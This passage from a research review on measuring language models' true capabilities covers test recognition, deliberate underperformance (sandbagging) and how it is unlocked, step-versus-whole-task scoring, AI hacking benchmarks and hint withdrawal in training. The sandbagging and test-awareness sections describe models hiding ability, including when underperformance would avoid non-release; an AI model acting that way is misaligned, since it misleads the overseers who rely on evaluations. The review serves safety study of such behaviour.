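Developers can look for such recognition by checking how often a model mentions that it is in a test, but a lack of mentions is only weak evidence that the model hasn't recognized the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this check and cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Developers can also make tests more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), simulated use of GPT-5.2 brought three measures of test recognition to within 2.6 times their rates in real use, much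 closer than traditional tests did. This is useful progress, but a difference between the settings remains, and Ryd and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish how small it must be before recovery carries over.

### Is artificial sandbagging too easy to remove?

All of these models underperformed because someone had recently trained them to. Such a habit may be shallower than one a model develops by itself during its general training, and a few demonstrations might remove only the shallower one. Taylor and colleagues warn about this in their own study, and The Decoder raises the same objection to Ryd and colleagues' results.

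Ryd and colleagues gave the first team full knowledge of the second team's methods, which should make the estimates conservative. This is a good answer to the worry that the sandbagging was naive. It is less convincing on how deeply the sandbagging was ingrained, because the first team still had to create it through a short, narrow round of training.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested depth more directly. They used very small models, with 18 million parameters, and locked some from the start of training and others only after they had learned the task. The models locked from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the number was still small. The task was to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers, so the result offers limited reassurance about large language models.

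*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that another technique, grafting, closed 94% to 101% of the performance gap on eleven password-locked models. The lock had a similar internal structure in models that learned to underperform through rewards instead of a password. But these models were still trained to underperform, and the paper leaves open whether grafting would work on sandbagging that arises naturally.

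Researchers can't easily test weak supervision and task decomposition on a model that hides its ability unprompted. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that AI systems scheme against their developers. In the sandbagging studies it describes, the experimenters had told the model to give wrong answers, or had given it a goal and told it that scoring above 50% would prevent its release. These studies show that models can underperform on purpose, but they don't provide a model that began to do so unprompted.

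The failures in these experiments are probably better guides to harder cases than the successes. If reinforcement learning with a weak judge cannot recover an ability that researchers recently hid on purpose, it seems unlikely to recover one that is more deeply hidden. A 99% recovery rate, however, does not show that the method would work in those harder cases. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their results are weaker evidence about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate ones. Their models had recently practised giving good answers with the password, so those answers may have been unusually easy to recover. A model that has never done a task well because nobody found the right prompt or budget may need many more examples.

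Ryd and colleagues also used short tasks that a model completes in one step. The Decoder points out that a model working on a long programming or research project would have many more chances to underperform, for example by reading the wrong data file, and that its supervisor would find it harder to tell deliberate sabotage from an honest mistake.

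## Experiments that compare divided tasks with whole tasks

Some experimenters have tested the same models on individual steps and on whole tasks to see whether step scores predict success on a whole task. The step scores understated the models' ability on whole tasks in one experiment and overstated it in another.

### Steps taken from the model's own runs

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone and expert best-of-N methods on ten tasks that a model could sometimes complete whole. In one, the model followed a trail of puzzles through a series of folders, and in another it worked out who had failed to give a present in a gift exchange. Each task had two to eight milestones. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo the other four. For each task, the researchers ran the model 100 times from start to finish. They also took 100 samples of each milestone, starting later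 milestones from the model's own successful runs.

They marked the full runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the model submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order, as well as at the end. Under the lenient rule, only the final answer counted.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Full runs, strict rule | Full runs, lenient rule | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
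| Doubling a number repeatedly | 95.2% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |
| Analysing food sales | 76.9% | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 55.6% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 39.2% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Collatz number sequence | 66.6% | 72% | 76% | 13.8% |
| Gift exchange | 31.7% | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
| Debugging a program | 36.4% | 30% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 24.8% | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
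| Marathon pace | 17.6% | 20% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Modifying a small program | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |

Under the strict rule, the milestone estimates were good, with only one observed rate falling outside the 97.5% interval around its estimate. The exception was the small program, which the model completed once in 100 runs. The upper end of its interval was 0.3%, and a model with that success rate would succeed at least once in 100 runs about a quarter of the time, so this miss may be due to chance.

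Under the lenient rule, the estimates were too low for all ten tasks, and seven of the observed rates fell outside their intervals. Some misses were narrow, as on the Collatz task, where the model succeeded in 76% of runs and the interval ended at 75.3%. Others were far too large to be chance. The estimate for the freon task was 56%, but the model succeeded in 91% of runs. Both rules apply to the same 100 runs, so the table also shows the source of the error. In 33 of the freon runs, the model missed a milestone but still got the right answer, and the milestone method counts such runs as failures.

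The error can be proportionally much larger when success is rare. The estimate for the small program was 1 in 1,000, but the model produced the right final answer in 3 of 100 runs, or 30 times as often. Three successes are too few to give a precise ratio, but the estimate was clearly too low.

The full runs were not entirely unaided either. For both full runs and milestone tests, the researchers used the same prompt, which included instructions on when to submit intermediate answers. If they had given the model only the final question, it might have forgotten a step or found a shorter route.

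For the other method, an expert guided three runs of each task, choosing from 16 continuations at every turn. The estimates were too low for every task and hardly followed the real success rates. The estimate for the small program, the hardest of the ten tasks, was twice the estimate for the doubling task, the easiest. The doubling estimate of 0.4% is about 1/2⁸, the formula's penalty for eight easy steps. Højmark and colleagues left failed guided runs out of the average, which can only have raised the estimates.

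### Steps set as separate tasks

Højmark and colleagues measured each step as part of a longer run. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) gave the model each step as a separate task, with its own instructions and a fresh conversation. They then calculated how well the model would do on the whole task if it used the same skills there, and compared this with its actual performance.

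The tasks take place in a simulated world of blocks that the model controls by typing commands. In one task, it has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure each one as often as it likes, but every reading has a random error, typically 10% of the block's height. A single reading of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, while the average of nine readings is off by about a third of a centimetre. A model that measures each block many times can usually find the two tallest.

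The skill this task needs is estimating heights. To measure it, the researchers ask the model only for the height of one block and record its error. They then simulate the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, they add one of the recorded errors to the true height of every block, choose the two blocks that now seem tallest, and note the real height of the tower. The average is the height the model should reach. The measure of goal-directedness is

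(actual height − random height) / (predicted height − random height)

where the random height comes from choosing two blocks blindly. A random pair averages 15 cm. If the simulation predicts 16.8 cm and the model's towers average 16.2 cm (invented figures), the ratio is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measuring allows.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their results on the tower task were too close to 1 to be sure they were below it. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run of a related task with two towers, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that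 it should probably take more measurements, and built the towers without doing so. Two of its readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, a difference too small to establish with one measurement of each block.

The loss varied with the model and the step. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building an arrangement that someone else had specified. When they also had to plan the arrangement, they did no better than the other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did the building step as well within the larger task as on its own.

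To test whether the Gemini models did worse on the whole task because models get worse as a conversation grows longer, the researchers gave them the measuring steps one after another in a single conversation and then asked for the tower. The models generally did better than when they received the whole task at once, even though the conversation was at least as long. Dividing the task told them nothing about the blocks, and it apparently helped because it made each measurement a separate task to complete properly. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" also improved its towers, but they remained far below the predicted height.

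Everitt and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a lack of motivation. They acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. The cause matters little to someone who wants to use the model as it is, because the step scores overestimate how well it builds towers either way. The step scores may be more useful to an evaluator worried about what a better prompt could bring out. The ratios probably make the smaller models look slightly better than they are, because the researchers left out runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps.

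### Why the errors run in opposite directions

Both results could hold for the same model on the same task. Suppose a task has two steps, and in full runs the model passes step one 60% of the time and, when it does, passes step two 90% of the time. When it fails step one, it still reaches the right final answer half the time by another route. Its success rate on the whole task is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%.

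An evaluator who measures the steps within the model's own runs will multiply 60% by 90% and predict 54%, which is too low because it leaves out the other route. If the model takes more care over a step when it is the only task, and passes each one 95% of the time, an evaluator who tests the steps separately will predict about 90%. That is too high because the model is less careful in full runs. If it had passed each separate test 86% of the time, the prediction would have been 74%, which is correct, but only because the two errors cancel. A correct prediction for one task is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on the next.

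Testing steps separately can also overstate a model's ability, because the model doesn't have to work out what the steps are. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this in the video game Minecraft. About a third of its 813 tasks have a single step. The others combine two to four steps that the instructions do not fully list, so a model may have to work out, for example, that it needs a tool before it can mine a block. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 77.7% of the single-step tasks but 23.9% of the combined ones.

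Some of that drop is expected, because a combined task fails if any of its steps fails. At 77.7% per step, the model would complete 60% of two-step tasks, 47% of three-step tasks and 36% of four-step tasks, or about half of the combined tasks overall. It completed fewer than half that many. Having to discover the missing steps is a likely reason for the rest of the drop, but the comparison is not exact, because the combined tasks are not simply the single-step tasks joined together and their steps may be harder.

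### Security exercises with and without guidance

Researchers have compared guided and unguided scores on more realistic hacking tasks. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 exercises from security competitions, in which contestants break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The fastest human team on each exercise took between two minutes and almost 25 hours. Zhang and colleagues divided each exercise into a series of questions, the last of which asked for the hidden text. This let them compare how often a model found the text by itself with how often it did so after working through the earlier questions.

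The eight models together solved 35 exercises when guided by the questions and 31 alone, out of 320 attempts each way. Four models solved more exercises with guidance, three solved fewer and one solved the same number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from seven to six, while GPT-4o rose from five to seven. Each model had only one attempt at each exercise, so many of these differences could be chance.

The two conditions also had different limits on actions. A model could take 15 actions without guidance, or five per question with it. The guided limit often allowed more actions in total but only five for the last question. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of guidance, and a model that did worse with it may simply have run out of actions.

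Guidance did help with some harder exercises. No model working without it solved an exercise that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but GPT-4o solved a 52-minute exercise with guidance. In a later round with three attempts and a more flexible command line, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 20% of the exercises alone and 27.5% with guidance, including one that had taken people just over two hours.

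Some questions revealed the answers to earlier ones. In one exercise, GPT-4o failed to identify a faulty file, but the next question named it. GPT-4o answered that question and the rest correctly, including the last. This counts as a success with guidance and as four correct answers out of five. Partial scores like these can misrepresent performance on whole tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the largest share of the questions, 46.8%, but solved only 10% of the exercises without guidance.

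The 11-minute limit no longer holds. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every exercise at the first attempt without hints. Anthropic uses 35 of the 40 exercises, so the scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2024, but guidance cannot raise them any further.

Each exercise tests only a few skills, so passing all of them does not establish that a model can carry out a long attack. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, or 69%, and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. If every step is equally hard, a 30% completion rate implies a success rate of about 96% at each step. The 69% is much lower because an attempt that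 fails early never reaches the later steps. Treating it as the success rate at each step would wrongly imply that the model had almost no chance of finishing.

### Training a model to answer without the division

A developer can also divide tasks while training a model and then test it on whole tasks. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a method of this kind for questions that no person can answer. An expert breaks a hard question into easier ones, passes them to copies of the model and combines the answers. The model is then trained to give the combined answer from the original question alone. Once it has improved, its copies can help the expert answer harder questions, and those answers become the next training material.

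In one of the five test problems, the model sees a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and it has to say where an item will be after up to 63 applications of the rule. To find an item's position after 16 applications, the expert asks where it will be after eight, and then where an item starting from that position will be after eight more. A model that has learned to answer for eight applications can therefore help produce training answers for 16, and later for 32. By the end of training, it answers such questions in one go.

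The model learned all five problems almost as fast as a copy trained on correct answers. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas the expert had to divide only 6,000 to 24,000 questions per problem. A second model learned from those to imitate the expert and divided the rest. The expert was a short program, because the problems were chosen to have a known method of division and answers that could be checked.

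These results are good evidence of unaided ability, since the trained model receives no smaller questions in the test. Christiano and colleagues also compared the model alone with the assisted system throughout training on the problem about moving items. The model alone was always less accurate, as one would expect since it learns by imitating the assisted system, but it kept catching up as training continued, making up much of the accuracy lost without the help.

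The model answered at random when training began, so iterated amplification created the ability. An evaluator therefore cannot use these results to learn what an existing language model could do before such training. Christiano and colleagues also say that their experiments do not show whether people can divide interesting real tasks. Even if people can, mistakes may build up. If a model's mistakes are independent and it is right about eight moves 98% of the time, it will get both halves of a 16-move question right only about 96% of the time.

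### Keeping the division in use

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, by Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), applied a related method to a real task but always kept the task divided. Their model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, while the books used in training averaged over 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People trained it by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. They could do this quickly because they only had to compare a summary with the passage or group of summaries it was made from.

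The researchers tested the system on 40 popular books published after GPT-3's training. People who had read the books rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Human summaries sometimes received those ratings too, but on average the model did much worse than people. Its summaries of whole books received significantly lower ratings than its work on any of the separate steps.

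How people scored the steps helps explain the difference. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for "their hand", meaning for a dance, and the model took this for a marriage proposal. A summary at the next level that repeated the mistake could still score highly, because the scorer compared it only with the summaries below. A reader of the whole book sees the mistakes from every level at once. In this case, the step scores made the final summary seem better than it was, even though the model worked in the same way throughout.

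Wu and colleagues did not train a model to summarise a whole book directly, which would have required it to take in far more text at a time. Their ratings therefore cannot show whether GPT-3 had learned to summarise undivided books, but they fairly measure what it could do with the program that divided them. That program treats every book the same way and needs no human help once it starts, so an evaluator can reasonably count it as part of the harness and include it in the stated tools.

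The model also needed surprisingly little training on the upper levels. A version trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary above them did about as well on whole books as a version trained at every level. It had learned a step that the program could repeat many times. However, Wu and colleagues point out that small signs of growing love or resentment may be too minor to include in any chapter summary, even if together they form a main theme of the book. A model able to read the whole book at once might do better without the division, and its score on the divided task would then understate what it can do.

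### Long tasks that succeed only in pieces

Models with longer memories may still need tasks divided for them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) examines more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in four areas of work. As tasks grew longer, failures of planning and memory came to dominate. Another language model classified the failures, and its labels agreed well with those of human markers. Setting the steps as separate tasks removes much of both difficulties, because the evaluator supplies the plan and the model has less to remember. Testing the steps separately is therefore likely to overstate what a model can do unaided, and to do so more on long tasks than on short ones.

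*LEAD* (2026) compares two ways of helping models through long puzzles whose individual steps are easy. One periodically restarts the model with a short summary of what it needs to continue, and the other makes it work on each step in isolation. Isolating the steps accounted for most of the improvement in reliability, so the length of the text was not the main problem. This agrees with the Gemini results from the blocks world, where models did better with one step at a time even in a long conversation.

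Isolation also lets a developer run each step several times and take the most common answer. A model that gets each step of a 100-step puzzle right 90% of the time will complete the puzzle about once in 38,000 attempts. If it answers each step five times and takes a majority vote, it gets each step right 99.1% of the time and completes the puzzle in about 42% of attempts. But voting lowers accuracy at a step where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If the model is right at one step only 30% of the time, a vote of five lowers that to 16%, and the chance of completing the puzzle drops to about 7%, even though the average step score hardly changes. *LEAD* describes this bottleneck, in which one consistently wrong step makes success practically impossible for a model that is good at all the others.

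Sometimes a model can divide the task itself. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models had to look up a series of values and combine them in a single reply. Models not specially trained to reason could chain only a few steps unless they wrote out their work. Among the leading models of the time, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Writing out the steps divides the task, but the model is still working unaided if it does this unprompted and within the stated budget. A test that allowed only a final answer would underestimate these models.

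Developers can also build the division into the software. The harness in *OneDayAgent* (2026) splits an everyday request into an ordered list of smaller jobs, has a language model carry them out with tools, and combines the results into a finished product. This is meant to avoid overloading the model with a single long run. If the model will be used with the same harness, the score with the harness is the relevant one. Using the model on whole requests without the harness requires a separate test, because the first score doesn't show how much of the success depended on dividing the task.

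## Experiments that withdraw hints during training

Developers can withdraw help during training so that the model doesn't need it afterward. Researchers have tried this mainly on mathematics problems that are too hard for the model. They put part of the solution in the prompt, train the model by reinforcement learning, and then shorten or remove the hint. They test the final model without hints, so a model that had learned only to follow hints would score poorly.

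### Why hard problems need a hint

Reinforcement learning works only if some attempts score higher than others. These studies use versions of a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, often eight or 16. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then strengthens the attempts that scored above the group's average and weakens those below it. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. If the model solves the problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures is

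1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 8% for a problem the model solves 1% of the time, and 99% for one it solves half the time.

A hint raises p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose a solution takes two insights and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of finding each. It will solve the problem once in 10,000 attempts by itself, but once in 100 if the prompt supplies the first insight. *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version, in which a suitable hint cuts the number of attempts needed from N to roughly √N. The arithmetic is the same as in the milestone formula, but here the hint is used to train the model.

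The successful attempts are answers to a prompt that contains the hint. Training makes them more likely when the model is given that prompt again, but the final test is needed to check whether they also become more likely without the hint.

### Shortening the hint

Li and colleagues trained Nemotron-1.5B, a small model already specialised in mathematics, on hard problems from a public collection. Each problem came with the first half of a written solution as a hint for 100 training steps, then with only the first quarter for the next 1,900. On five sets of competition problems without hints, the model's average score rose from 53.14% before this training to 63.26% after it.

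Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 7.3 points of that 10.1-point improvement. Another copy, trained for 2,000 steps on the same problems without hints, reached 60.44%. The hints added the other 2.8 points. They also saved time, since the copy with hints had already reached 61.05% after 1,100 steps.

Before training, Li and colleagues ran the model eight times on each of about 26,000 problems with hints of different lengths, in effect testing how the original model performed as hints were withdrawn. By their counts, it succeeded 90% of the time with half the solution in the prompt, 61% with a quarter and 57% with no hint. Cutting the hint from half to a quarter therefore removed nearly all of its benefit, even though every prompt still contained a hint. Unsurprisingly, a further stage of training without hints brought no significant gain.

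A copy that saw half of each solution for all 2,000 steps reached 60.26%, about the same as the copy that never saw a hint. This could mean the first copy came to depend on the hints. But Li and colleagues also observed that the model's answers started getting less varied after about 100 steps with the longer hints. Reinforcement learning then has fewer alternatives to choose from, which could hold back even a model that doesn't depend on hints.

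The trained model also solved some problems that the original never solved. Each model had 32 attempts at each of the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. The original left 11 problems unsolved and the trained model left five. This is only weak evidence that training created an ability, because a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 32 attempts about half the time.

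In 2024, Yuntian Deng and colleagues had already withdrawn a model's own written reasoning in stages, using a method they called stepwise internalization. They fine-tuned models on worked examples and deleted more of the working as training went on, until the models gave only the answer. Their schedule ended with no support, whereas the best schedule in the hint experiment ended with a quarter of the solution still in the prompt.

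### Removing the hint piece by piece

The opening of a solution may contain only routine steps that the model could manage anyway. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses hints by their importance. In its method, PieceHint, GPT-4 divides each solution into steps and rates each step from 1 to 5 for originality, difficulty and how much the rest of the solution depends on it. Problems that the model rarely solves start with their three highest-rated steps as hints, somewhat easier problems start with one, and the easiest start with none. A problem loses its lowest-rated remaining hint after every second time it comes up in training, so even the hardest problems have no hints left after coming up six times.

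One of their examples shows how much such hints can reveal. A farmer keeps chickens, rabbits and geese. At night the geese stand on one foot and the chickens hide their heads, yet the difference between the number of feet and the number of heads stays the same. There are 56 feet by day, and the question is how many heads are visible at night. Solving it depends on realising that there are as many geese as chickens. The model failed all 16 attempts without a hint, and the first three steps of the solution raised its success rate only to about 6%. With the three highest-rated steps, it succeeded in seven of 16 attempts. But one of those steps works out that there are 14 chickens and rabbits, and 14 is also the answer to the problem, so seven out of 16 would be a very poor estimate of what the model could do alone.

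The main test used six sets of mathematics problems, again without hints. The Nemotron model averaged 55.5% before training and 62.6% after training with gradual withdrawal of hints. A copy that kept its hints throughout training reached 60.8%. The choice of hint mattered more than the withdrawal, since using the first half of each solution instead of the highest-rated steps gave only 56.5%.

### Does gradual withdrawal rule out dependence?

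Fang and colleagues interpret the 1.8-point gap between gradual withdrawal and permanent hints in two incompatible ways. In their main discussion, they say that permanent hints made the model rely on them too much, so it did worse in the test, as the guidance hypothesis about human practice would predict. In an appendix, they argue that if training amplified dependence, models trained with permanent hints would do worse once the hints were gone, and that their results show the opposite. But the model trained with permanent hints did do worse, so the result can't be evidence that no dependence arose.

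It is not good evidence of dependence either, because Fang and colleagues did not train a copy of the model on the same problems for the same time without hints. That comparison is needed to tell whether permanent hints did any harm. They list a "No Hints (baseline)" score of 55.5%, but this is the model's score before training. They trained a larger model, with seven billion parameters, without hints, but did not train it with permanent hints.

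| Experiment | Before training | Trained without hints | Trained with permanent hints | Trained with hints reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters | 53.1% | 60.4% | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| Fang and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters | 55.5% | not reported | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| Fang and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 53.4% | 58.8% | not reported | 62.9% |

The two groups used different tests, so the averages are comparable only within a row. In the one complete row, permanent hints were no better than no hints. In the second row, permanent hints raised the average by 5.3 points over the original model, but training without hints might have raised it as much. When Fang and colleagues gave the model contradictory hints, it still improved from 44.0% to 50.6% on AIME 2024. With proper hints, it reached 54.5%. Much of the improvement apparently came from practice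 on suitable problems, whatever the hints contained.

Even if the missing score were available, the gap of 1.8 points could have several explanations. The copy with permanent hints may have come to depend on them. It also had less practice on problems without hints, which made up the test. Hints can also make a problem too easy to learn from. If a hint raises the success rate to 99%, all 16 attempts will succeed about 85% of the time, and when they do, training on that problem changes nothing.

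A better test of dependence would score each trained copy both with and without hints, but neither group reports scores with hints after training. If training caused dependence, removing the hints would lower the score more for the copy trained with them than for the copy trained without them. A drop alone would prove little, because a hint contains part of the solution and should help any model that can use it. The original Nemotron model's score already fell from 90% to 57% without the longer hints.

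### Hint reliance

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure that uses the probabilities a model assigns to its own answers. For a correct answer that the model wrote with a hint in the prompt,

hint reliance = log(probability with the hint) − log(probability without it)

A reliance of 0 means that the model was just as likely to write this answer without the hint. A reliance of 2 means that the answer becomes about seven times less likely when the hint is gone. If ρ is the average over all the correct answers that the model gives with the hint, then

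unaided success rate ≥ hinted success rate × exp(−ρ)

Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time with a hint. If ρ is 0.1, it must solve the problem at least 72% of the time without the hint. If ρ is 2, that minimum falls to 11%.

The proof writes the probability of a particular correct answer as the chance that the model succeeds at all, multiplied by the chance that a success takes the form of that answer. The answer's reliance is therefore log(hinted success rate / unaided success rate) plus the corresponding logarithm for the second factor. Averaged over the correct hinted answers, this second logarithm is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is never negative. So ρ is at least log(hinted success rate / unaided success rate), and rearranging this gives the bound.

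The guarantee can be much lower than the true rate. Suppose that without a hint, a model solves a problem by algebra 40% of the time and with a diagram another 40%. With the hint "use algebra", it solves the problem by algebra 80% of the time and never with a diagram. If we treat each method as a single text, the reliance is log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69, and the bound guarantees only a 40% success rate without the hint, although the model succeeds 80% of the time with or without it. Xia and colleagues found a related problem with wording. When they introduced hints with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you", the model tended to begin its answers with "Given the hint". It would almost never write that without a hint, so its reliance rose whether or not its mathematics had changed.

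If the unaided success rate is high enough to measure, running the model without the hint is simpler and measures the rate directly. The bound could be more useful when success is so rare that every unaided attempt fails. An evaluator can take correct answers that the model wrote with the hint and calculate the probability of the model writing them without the hint, which requires no new attempts. Importance sampling can estimate the unaided rate from the same figures. The evaluator averages exp(−reliance) over the correct answers and multiplies this average by the hinted success rate. Like the bound, this estimate will miss any solution that the hint steers the model away from, such as the diagram.

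The bound is much weaker for long answers because reliance adds up over every token. If reliance averages only 0.005 per token in a 2,000-token solution, it totals 10, and a hinted success rate of 80% then guarantees an unaided rate of only about 1 in 28,000. Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the length of the answer so that they can compare hints fairly. This average is useful for ranking hints, but the bound applies only to the total. Putting 0.005 into the formula would wrongly guarantee an unaided success rate of almost 80%.

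### Hints that teach less when they help more

Xia and colleagues used the adjusted measure to train a second model to write hints. This model received the first model's failed attempt and the correct solution. The researchers rewarded it for hints that led to a mixture of successes and failures, and reduced the reward if the successes relied heavily on the hint. For comparison, they trained another hint writer without this reduction.

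| Model being trained | Before training | Trained without hints | Hints without the penalty | Hints with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 17.8% | 21.9% | 23.7% | 24.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 37.8% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 44.2% |

These are averages on mathematics tests without hints. Without the penalty, reliance climbed steadily during training, yet both models did better than the copies trained without hints. Greater reliance seems to have reduced the benefit of the hints but not eliminated it. The comparison with ordinary training somewhat favors hints, because writing and testing them made each training step take about 2.6 to 3.8 times as long. This matters less for the comparison between the two hint writers.

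The penalty also changed what the hints contained. For a geometry problem about the path traced by the intersection of two lines, the hint writer with the penalty gave 18 words of general advice to express the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. With this hint, the model succeeded in 13% of its attempts. The hint writer without the penalty used 108 words to define the coordinates and set up the equations, and the model succeeded in 38%. An evaluator comparing aided scores would have preferred the longer hint, although hints of that kind led to smaller gains in the final test.

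### When success with hints hides failure without them

*ADHint* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which mostly concerns models that answer questions about images, gives a stronger sign of dependence. Each hint is the opening of a stronger model's reasoning, which the model in training has to continue. Each group of 16 attempts contains eight with a hint and eight without. In one version of the training, which compared all 16 attempts with a single average, rewards kept rising for attempts with hints but collapsed for those without, so the aided scores alone would have shown steady progress.

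The common average helps explain the collapse. Suppose seven of the eight attempts with hints succeed, and one of the eight without hints does. Training then strengthens eight successful attempts, seven of which begin with text the model did not write. It also treats that text as part of the answer the model should learn, so the model can get better at continuing another model's reasoning without learning to start its own.

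The lasting damage may have been smaller than the collapse suggests. In a separate comparison on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, Zhang and colleagues made the same change to their method, and the model still averaged 57.7% on tests without hints. It averaged 58.6% with the full method and 56.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning. This may be because the tested version came from earlier in training, before the worst of the collapse.

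Some earlier hint methods did far worse. On the same Qwen model, three of them averaged between 25.6% and 51.8% without hints, all below ordinary reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues say that two of these methods can push training rewards above 0.9 while the model overfits to the hints. Taken at face value, these results are the best evidence in these studies that training with hints can make a model perform worse than training without them. But Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the rival methods themselves, and when some training runs crashed, they tested the last version saved before the crash. The solutions that supplied the hints were also much longer than those the methods were designed for. On text-only mathematics, the same three methods scored between 49.8% and 53.5%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning, so they did hardly any harm there.

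Their own method sets the length of each hint by how often the model fails without one. If the model always fails a problem, it gets about the first 20% of the solution, and if it fails six of eight attempts, it gets about 15%. The hints shrink as the model improves, and it also practises without them throughout training. When they raised the maximum hint from 20% to 60% of the solution, the average score fell from 58.6% to 56.2%, slightly below that of ordinary reinforcement learning. In the experiments on Nemotron, showing half of each solution throughout training was also no better than showing none.

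### Hints hidden in worked examples

A developer can also use hints to prepare the training material, so that the training prompts themselves contain no hints. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) had a large Qwen model write out its reasoning on olympiad and other competition problems while a tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared its progress with a correct solution. When the Qwen model got stuck, the tutor cut its reasoning back to the last useful step and inserted a hint in the same style, and the Qwen model continued from there. If it remained stuck, the next hint revealed more. The researchers then trained a smaller Qwen model on the finished texts by ordinary fine-tuning.

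Without a tutor in the test, the smaller model solved 64.4% of AIME problems, compared with 60.6% for a copy that had learned from the large model's unedited reasoning (95% interval for the improvement: 1.0 to 6.9 points). On olympiad proofs, graded out of seven, the average score rose from 0.97 to 1.15. Help given to one model can therefore improve what another does unaided.

After training with hints, the smaller model wrote passages resembling the tutor's hints in 30.5% of its attempts at proofs. Copies trained without hints never did. These passages count as unaided work, because the model writes them itself within its own budget. They tended to appear at difficult points, and the words that followed were less predictable, as if the model were considering more alternatives. Mahdavi and colleagues don't claim that the passages caused the better scores. Attempts that contained them scored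 about half a point higher overall, but most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem.

Too much hinting also made the smaller model finish fewer proof attempts by itself. Some of the worked examples came from cases in which the large model had made no progress even with the tutor's strongest hints. After Mahdavi and colleagues removed 219 of these examples, the smaller model finished 927 of its 1,440 proof attempts by itself, up from 820. Its AIME score hardly changed, so a test that marked only final answers would not have shown this side effect, which could matter a great deal to someone using the model.

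### What the final score describes

As with training on weak labels, the final score in these experiments measures the trained model rather than the original. The original Nemotron model scored 53%, and it scored 63% on the same tests after 2,000 training steps in which the hints were gradually shortened. Reporting 63% as the original model's unaided capability would therefore overrate it by ten points. The 63% does show what a developer could achieve with the model given that much training and a large set of solved problems, but not whether the training elicited the ability or created it.

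If a model's weights change while the hints are withdrawn, a steady score doesn't show that the original model could solve the problems without hints. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems with long hints, and still solves 80% after a course of training in which the hints gradually disappear. If a copy that skipped this training solves only 20% without hints, the original model needed hints for most of the problems, and the training made up the difference.

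## Observation of systems in use

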